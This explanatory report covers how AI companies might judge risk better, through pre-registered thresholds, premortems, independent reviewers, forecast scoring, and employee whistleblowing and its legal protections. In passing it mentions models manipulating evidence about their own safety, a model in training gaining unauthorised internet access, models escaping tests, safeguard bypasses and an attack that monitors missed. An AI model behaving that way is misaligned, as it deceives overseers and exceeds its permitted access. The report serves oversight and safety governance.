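The best-supported practice is to decide in advance what would count as a bad result. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large, publicly funded American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After that, researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, and only 2 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit. Better standard care may explain part of the drop, because it left less room for improvement, but a drop that large suggests researchers had been choosing the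 outcomes that looked best. An AI company could write down, before testing a model, which score would trigger stronger safeguards. It could still add tests later, as long as it also reported the original results.

People can also write down their own estimates before a discussion. In an experiment that Jan Lorenz and colleagues published in 2011, students who saw one another's answers to factual questions gave more similar answers afterwards, but the group became no more accurate. Discussion can improve accuracy, though. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked thousands of people at an event in Buenos Aires to answer questions alone and then in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's original answers. It is probably best to estimate, discuss and estimate again, and to keep both sets of numbers. At Anthropic, by contrast, colleagues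 comment on a draft that already has a conclusion.

Assigning someone to argue against a decision seems to help less than having someone who really disagrees. In a 2001 study, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups where someone had been told to play the part. A company would therefore do better to choose critics from its most worried staff.

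Anthropic also had Claude review part of its August risk assessment. An AI model owns no shares in the company and may find errors that people miss. But Anthropic trained Claude, and the assessment was about how far anyone can trust Claude models. Anthropic also warns in its own policy that future models may be able to manipulate the evidence about their safety, so Claude's review can't replace an independent critic.

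In a "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Staff at an AI company could suppose that it is 2028, a terrorist has used their model to make a pathogen, and every test had put the model below the threshold. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method in 2010 on people who were judging a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing the pros and cons did. The study didn't show that their judgement improved, and a team that was already too worried might become even more worried. But AI company staff seem more likely to worry too little about the risks of their own work, and a premortem takes only about an hour.

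The evidence on independent reviewers is stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors recorded 7% of factories as over the legal limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the study can't show which mattered most.

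Anthropic's rule that outside reviewers can't own its shares solves only part of this problem, because the company still selects them, with the Trust's approval. Choosing reviewers at random from a qualified pool, and paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. Inside a company, where most staff own shares, it would help to pay a few reviewers entirely in cash.

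### Scoring forecasts

A company can also find out whose judgement to trust by keeping score. Staff give probabilities for events that will soon happen or not, and somebody compares these with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

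Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, make four forecasts for the next three months:

| Event | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past a new safeguard | Yes | 20% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| A new model crosses a biology threshold | No | 10% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| A model in training gets unauthorised internet access | Yes | 30% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
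| The company finishes a safety project on time | Yes | 90% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.29** | **0.11** |

Ana did slightly worse than someone who always says 50%. Her mistakes were all on the optimistic side, since she underestimated the likelihood of both bad events that happened. The company could easily draw the wrong conclusion from four forecasts, but after a hundred it would know whether she was habitually too optimistic about its work and could adjust for it.

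Anthropic already publishes something close to a forecast. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal system that finds ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its public reward programme combined. The company had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027, and says it met the goal on 6 October. It would be better to publish a number, because the forecast's Brier score is 0.16 if "moderate" meant 60% and 0.04 if it meant 80%. It would also be better for someone outside the company to decide whether it had met the goal.

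This method can't settle how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 each year. Ben estimates it correctly, while Ana estimates 1 in 10,000. In every year without a catastrophe, Ben scores 0.0001 and Ana scores 0.00000001. Ana's lower score looks better, although her estimate is 100 times too low. The chance of ten years in a row without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Even if a catastrophe happened, their scores for that year would barely differ, at 0.98 for Ben and nearly 1.00 for Ana. Other scoring rules would penalise Ana much more heavily, but only after a catastrophe, which might leave nobody to do the scoring.

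A company can instead score forecasts of smaller events that might precede a catastrophe, such as models escaping from tests or customers getting past safeguards. If people predict these well, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe probably deserve more weight, though a catastrophe may have different causes. The company will never be able to score their estimates of its marginal risk, because nobody will see what would have happened if it hadn't built its models.

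## When should an employee report a risk, and what protects those who do?

An employee who thinks her company has overlooked a serious danger should often report it even if she is probably wrong, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a disaster nobody warned about. But reporting can end her career, and the law protects her only if she reports certain kinds of concern to certain people.

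### The reporting threshold

Suppose an employee suspects that the safeguards on a new model don't work. Let p be the chance that she is right, B the benefit of a correct warning and C the cost of a false alarm. Reporting does more good than harm on average if

pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C/(C + B)

If B is nine times C, an employee should report any concern with more than a 10% chance of being real. She should therefore speak up if her evidence supports 15%. But if a stake in the work has led her to lower her estimate to 8%, she will stay silent. She won't feel that she is hiding anything, because by that estimate silence is the right choice.

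Retaliation raises her threshold further. If reporting costs her R whether or not she is right, she will report only if

p > (C + R)/(C + B)

If her own loss matters as much to her as the false alarm does, R equals C and her threshold is 20%. Society should count her loss too, but it would barely change the result, because delaying a major model might cost a company tens of millions of dollars, far more than most employees' shares are worth. But the shares are her own money, and most of the cost of a delay falls on other people. So even an employee who correctly estimates a 15% chance may keep quiet.

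The threshold also depends on how often managers act on correct warnings. If they act on only one in three, B falls from 9C to 3C, society's threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and the employee's rises from 20% to 50%. A company that protects employees who report risks but ignores their warnings will still receive few reports.

The harm a false alarm does depends on whom the employee tells. Telling the safety team privately may waste an hour of somebody's time. If a correct warning would do 99 times as much good as a false alarm would do harm, she should report any risk she thinks is at least 1% likely, so even an employee who has lowered her estimate to 8% should speak. Publishing confidential details could help a rival or a criminal, and if that would do as much harm as a correct warning would do good, she should be at least 50% sure before she publishes. It usually makes sense to start with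 the report that would do the least harm if she is wrong, and to go further only if the evidence gets stronger or nobody acts.

### Reporting, resigning and signing a letter

Whistleblowing means disclosing inside information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. Resigning in protest or signing an open letter is not whistleblowing unless it discloses such information, although people often use the word for any public criticism of an employer.

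*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. Outsiders learn from a resignation like his or Jacob Coxon's that someone who has worked inside a company is worried. A whistleblower can tell them which test the company skipped, and an investigator can check whether that is true. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" mostly gave opinions, which took less courage and revealed no secrets.

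Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who take specific information to managers or officials, so they do little for someone who just signs a letter or gives an interview. Resigning protects an employee from a vindictive manager, but she is still bound by the agreements she has signed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the June 2024 letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. That may be true, but a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out.

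On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. All four signatories then employed at OpenAI withheld their names.

They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems, had only weak obligations to share it, and used broad confidentiality agreements to stop staff from doing so. They asked companies to accept four principles:

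1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no financial punishment for it.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Freedom to raise concerns publicly, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it lets an employee decide that the other processes have failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, also distinguished trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. An employee can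 often reveal that a company skipped a test without revealing how it trained the model.

Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reported that OpenAI said it had reversed its policy. But the letter didn't bind any company, and people who wanted more than promises turned to legislators.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has two levels of protection. At one level, any employee may report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, including SB 53. The Act requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so their employees can report them for breaking those frameworks. A vague framework therefore gives employees less to report.

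The second level covers dangers that break no law, but it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that this phrase could cover a few members of the safety team or everyone who works on information security. The protection clearly excludes many contractors, whom companies often hire to find weaknesses in their models by attacking them. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

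The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's copy of the statute, *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

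The *EU AI Act* applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. It did not automatically cover retaliation over AI Act reports until 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. The EU's AI Office also began enforcing the Act on that date.

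People can report to the Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anonymously and in any EU language. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to tell them what it has done within three months. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI can use the tool, but AIWI warns that protection from retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco could file a report but have little protection beyond the Office's confidentiality.

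The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, includes its own version of these protections. Congress had enacted none of these by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious bills on frontier AI, which are also only proposals.

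| | California: breaches of law | California: catastrophic risk | European Union | Grassley's bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| Required belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | A reasonable belief, in good faith |
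| What counts | Any breach, including of SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
| Whom they may tell | Government, managers, or colleagues able to investigate | The state attorney general, a federal authority, managers, or covered colleagues able to investigate | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | The federal government, including Congress, or the employer |

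The EU directive protects people who go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. This is close to the fourth principle of the June 2024 letter. California's law has no similar protection for going public.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because companies rarely admit to retaliating. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

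The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A successful lawsuit would probably cost the company more, because the employee can claim damages and legal fees.

### Why AI risks fit these laws badly

Whistleblower laws work best when someone has documents showing that a company has already broken a rule, but a researcher worried about AI is often predicting that something legal will cause harm.

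Most complaints in the comments on "Pacing the Frontier" were about competition and speed, and it is legal to develop a dangerous technology quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written before SB 53 became law, suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well as reports of lawbreaking. New York's general whistleblower law already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public. SB 53 protects reports of only some risks. For example, if criminals used a model to carry out a huge cyberattack under their own direction, that wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under the Act, however many people it harmed.

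The Act doesn't attach a probability to "reasonable cause to believe". An employee presumably doesn't have to think that a catastrophe is more likely than not, because the law protects reports of a danger, and a 15% chance of mass death is a danger. But she does need grounds for thinking that more than 50 people could be hurt in one incident. LawAI worries that this requirement will discourage people from reporting, since experts can't agree on such estimates and she would be risking her job on hers. If she thinks that a model would kill hundreds of people through separate instances of bad medical advice, the Act may not protect her at all.

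SB 53 sets a looser standard for using its anonymous internal channel than for protection against retaliation. Staff may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but an employee who is identified and punished for a report can win her case only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest hunch can therefore use the channel properly and still lose her job without a remedy under the Act.

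The third problem is confidentiality. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as the most important reason to encourage whistleblowing about AI, because trade secrecy hides what outsiders would need to know. Confidentiality also makes reporting risky. An employee can give confidential information to California's attorney general, but LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. In the threshold, R is lower because the law protects the employee, but B is also lower because the attorney general may be unable to act.

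The problem of many hands makes this worse. If three facts together reveal a danger, an employee who knows only one of them may not have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

### Telling a safety group

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

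The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to outsiders was part of his job.

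Twenty Democratic members of Congress called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". That may be the wrong word, since the researchers deny disclosing anything they shouldn't have. Even if they did, the law probably wouldn't protect them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects employees who give information to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

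Bullock has a point, because a nonprofit may be no better than anyone else at guarding a secret, and staff could justify almost any leak by choosing a friendly group to receive it. But the argument is weaker for evaluators the company has invited in. The company has already decided to let them see sensitive material, and they can't do their work if employees fear being fired for a frank answer. Legislators could add officially appointed evaluators to the list of people staff may tell, and protect the evaluators themselves, whom SB 53 leaves out.

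Safety researchers fired by OpenAI said their dismissal might have a "chilling" effect on other staff, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). This could happen even if OpenAI was right about what they did, because their former colleagues can't see the evidence and may conclude that any conversation with a safety group is dangerous.

### Reporting inside the company

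Employees should raise most concerns inside the company first, where a false alarm does the least damage. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for these reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform the board about reports quarterly.

Companies' policies on reporting risks vary. The xAI framework assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) allowed staff to report breaches of the framework anonymously and promised them protection from retaliation. It also mentioned protection for staff who tell the government about "imminent threats to public safety", which leaves out concerns about models further in the future. The evaluation gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" but found that the policy lacked detail. Such a score measures only what a company has written, and staff may not believe it.

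Anthropic promised in 2024 not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and its staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Little more than a year later, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

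These policies work only if staff can recognise a serious problem and trust the people they tell. About half of the respondents to AIWI's earlier survey weren't confident they could recognise one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may also censor themselves because they have signed confidentiality agreements or because everyone gains when the company's value rises. An employee who delays a launch may cost herself and her friends money. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow and forbid. A company could also ask staff each year whether they know where to report, whether they would, and what they expect would happen next, and publish the answers.

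A reporting channel can fail even when employees use it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to the members of Congress, who cited the *New York Times*. OpenAI later replayed the attack with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The company built those monitors knowing what had gone wrong, so they probably did better than anything it could have had at the time. Still, the employees seem to have identified the right problem and told the right people, but their warning made no difference.

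### Whistleblowers in other industries

Research on corporate fraud shows that whistleblowers often fare badly. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was out of a job, had quit under pressure or had significantly different duties afterwards.

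Those were major scandals, in which companies had the most to lose. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed ordinary federal employees in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified said they had faced reprisals or threats. An AI researcher can't calculate her own odds from either figure, but they suggest that R is often large. If she has a one-in-three chance of losing $3 million in unvested shares, her expected loss is $1 million, not counting the possible loss of friends and her career.

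Internal reports often turn out to be right. Navex, a company that sells reporting systems, found that its typical customer upheld about 45% of the reports it investigated in 2023. Most such reports concern matters like harassment or expenses, which are easier to check than a forecast about AI, and the companies were judging complaints about themselves. If AI staff followed a 10% threshold, a much smaller share of their reports might prove correct. Managers shouldn't take that as a sign that people are reporting too much.

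Companies that receive more internal reports may be better off. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined about two million such reports from more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may make people more willing to speak up.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends that a government programme for AI should pay whistleblowers, protect them, let them stay anonymous and advise people who are still deciding whether to report. Everyone in the cases blew the whistle, so there is no direct evidence of what would have persuaded those who kept quiet.

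The fraud study offers some evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money the government recovers. This is especially relevant in healthcare, where the government pays so many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere, though the sectors differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

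Paying employees a share of the money recovered would be harder in AI, because a harm that hasn't happened yet produces no money to share. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million. Even if California gave the employee who reported the risk 30% of that, she would receive $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. A fund paid for by the companies could offer larger rewards, but it would also attract people with weak cases.

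### False alarms, leaks and mistaken reporters

Whistleblowers can be wrong, and like campaigners, they have biases. An employee who has lost an argument over a promotion may easily believe that the winner is reckless. Rewards for reporting would add a financial motive.

An investigator should still check the claim rather than the motive, and the "reasonable cause" standard roughly does this because it depends on what evidence the person had. An employee could do some of the checking herself before reporting, by writing down what she saw separately from what she infers and asking a colleague who isn't worried to suggest harmless explanations for the evidence. This takes an afternoon and is worth doing unless the danger is urgent. But she shouldn't wait until she can answer every objection, because that would raise her threshold for reporting far above 10%.

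Public false alarms do more harm than private ones. If three former employees announce disasters that don't happen, people will take the fourth, who may be right, less seriously. Leaks can also do direct harm. A detailed account of how to get past a model's biological-weapons filter would help anyone who wanted to do so, even if the person who published it was right that the filter was inadequate. An employee who finds such a flaw should give the details only to people who can fix it or order the company to fix it, and tell everyone else at most that it exists.

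A company can also take some of the judgement out of reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses and mistakes. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI company could also base reporting on events, by listing those that staff must always report, such as a model reaching the internet without permission or a team cutting short a planned test. An employee who sees one wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a disaster, so understating it as 8% rather than 15% wouldn't affect whether she had to report the event.
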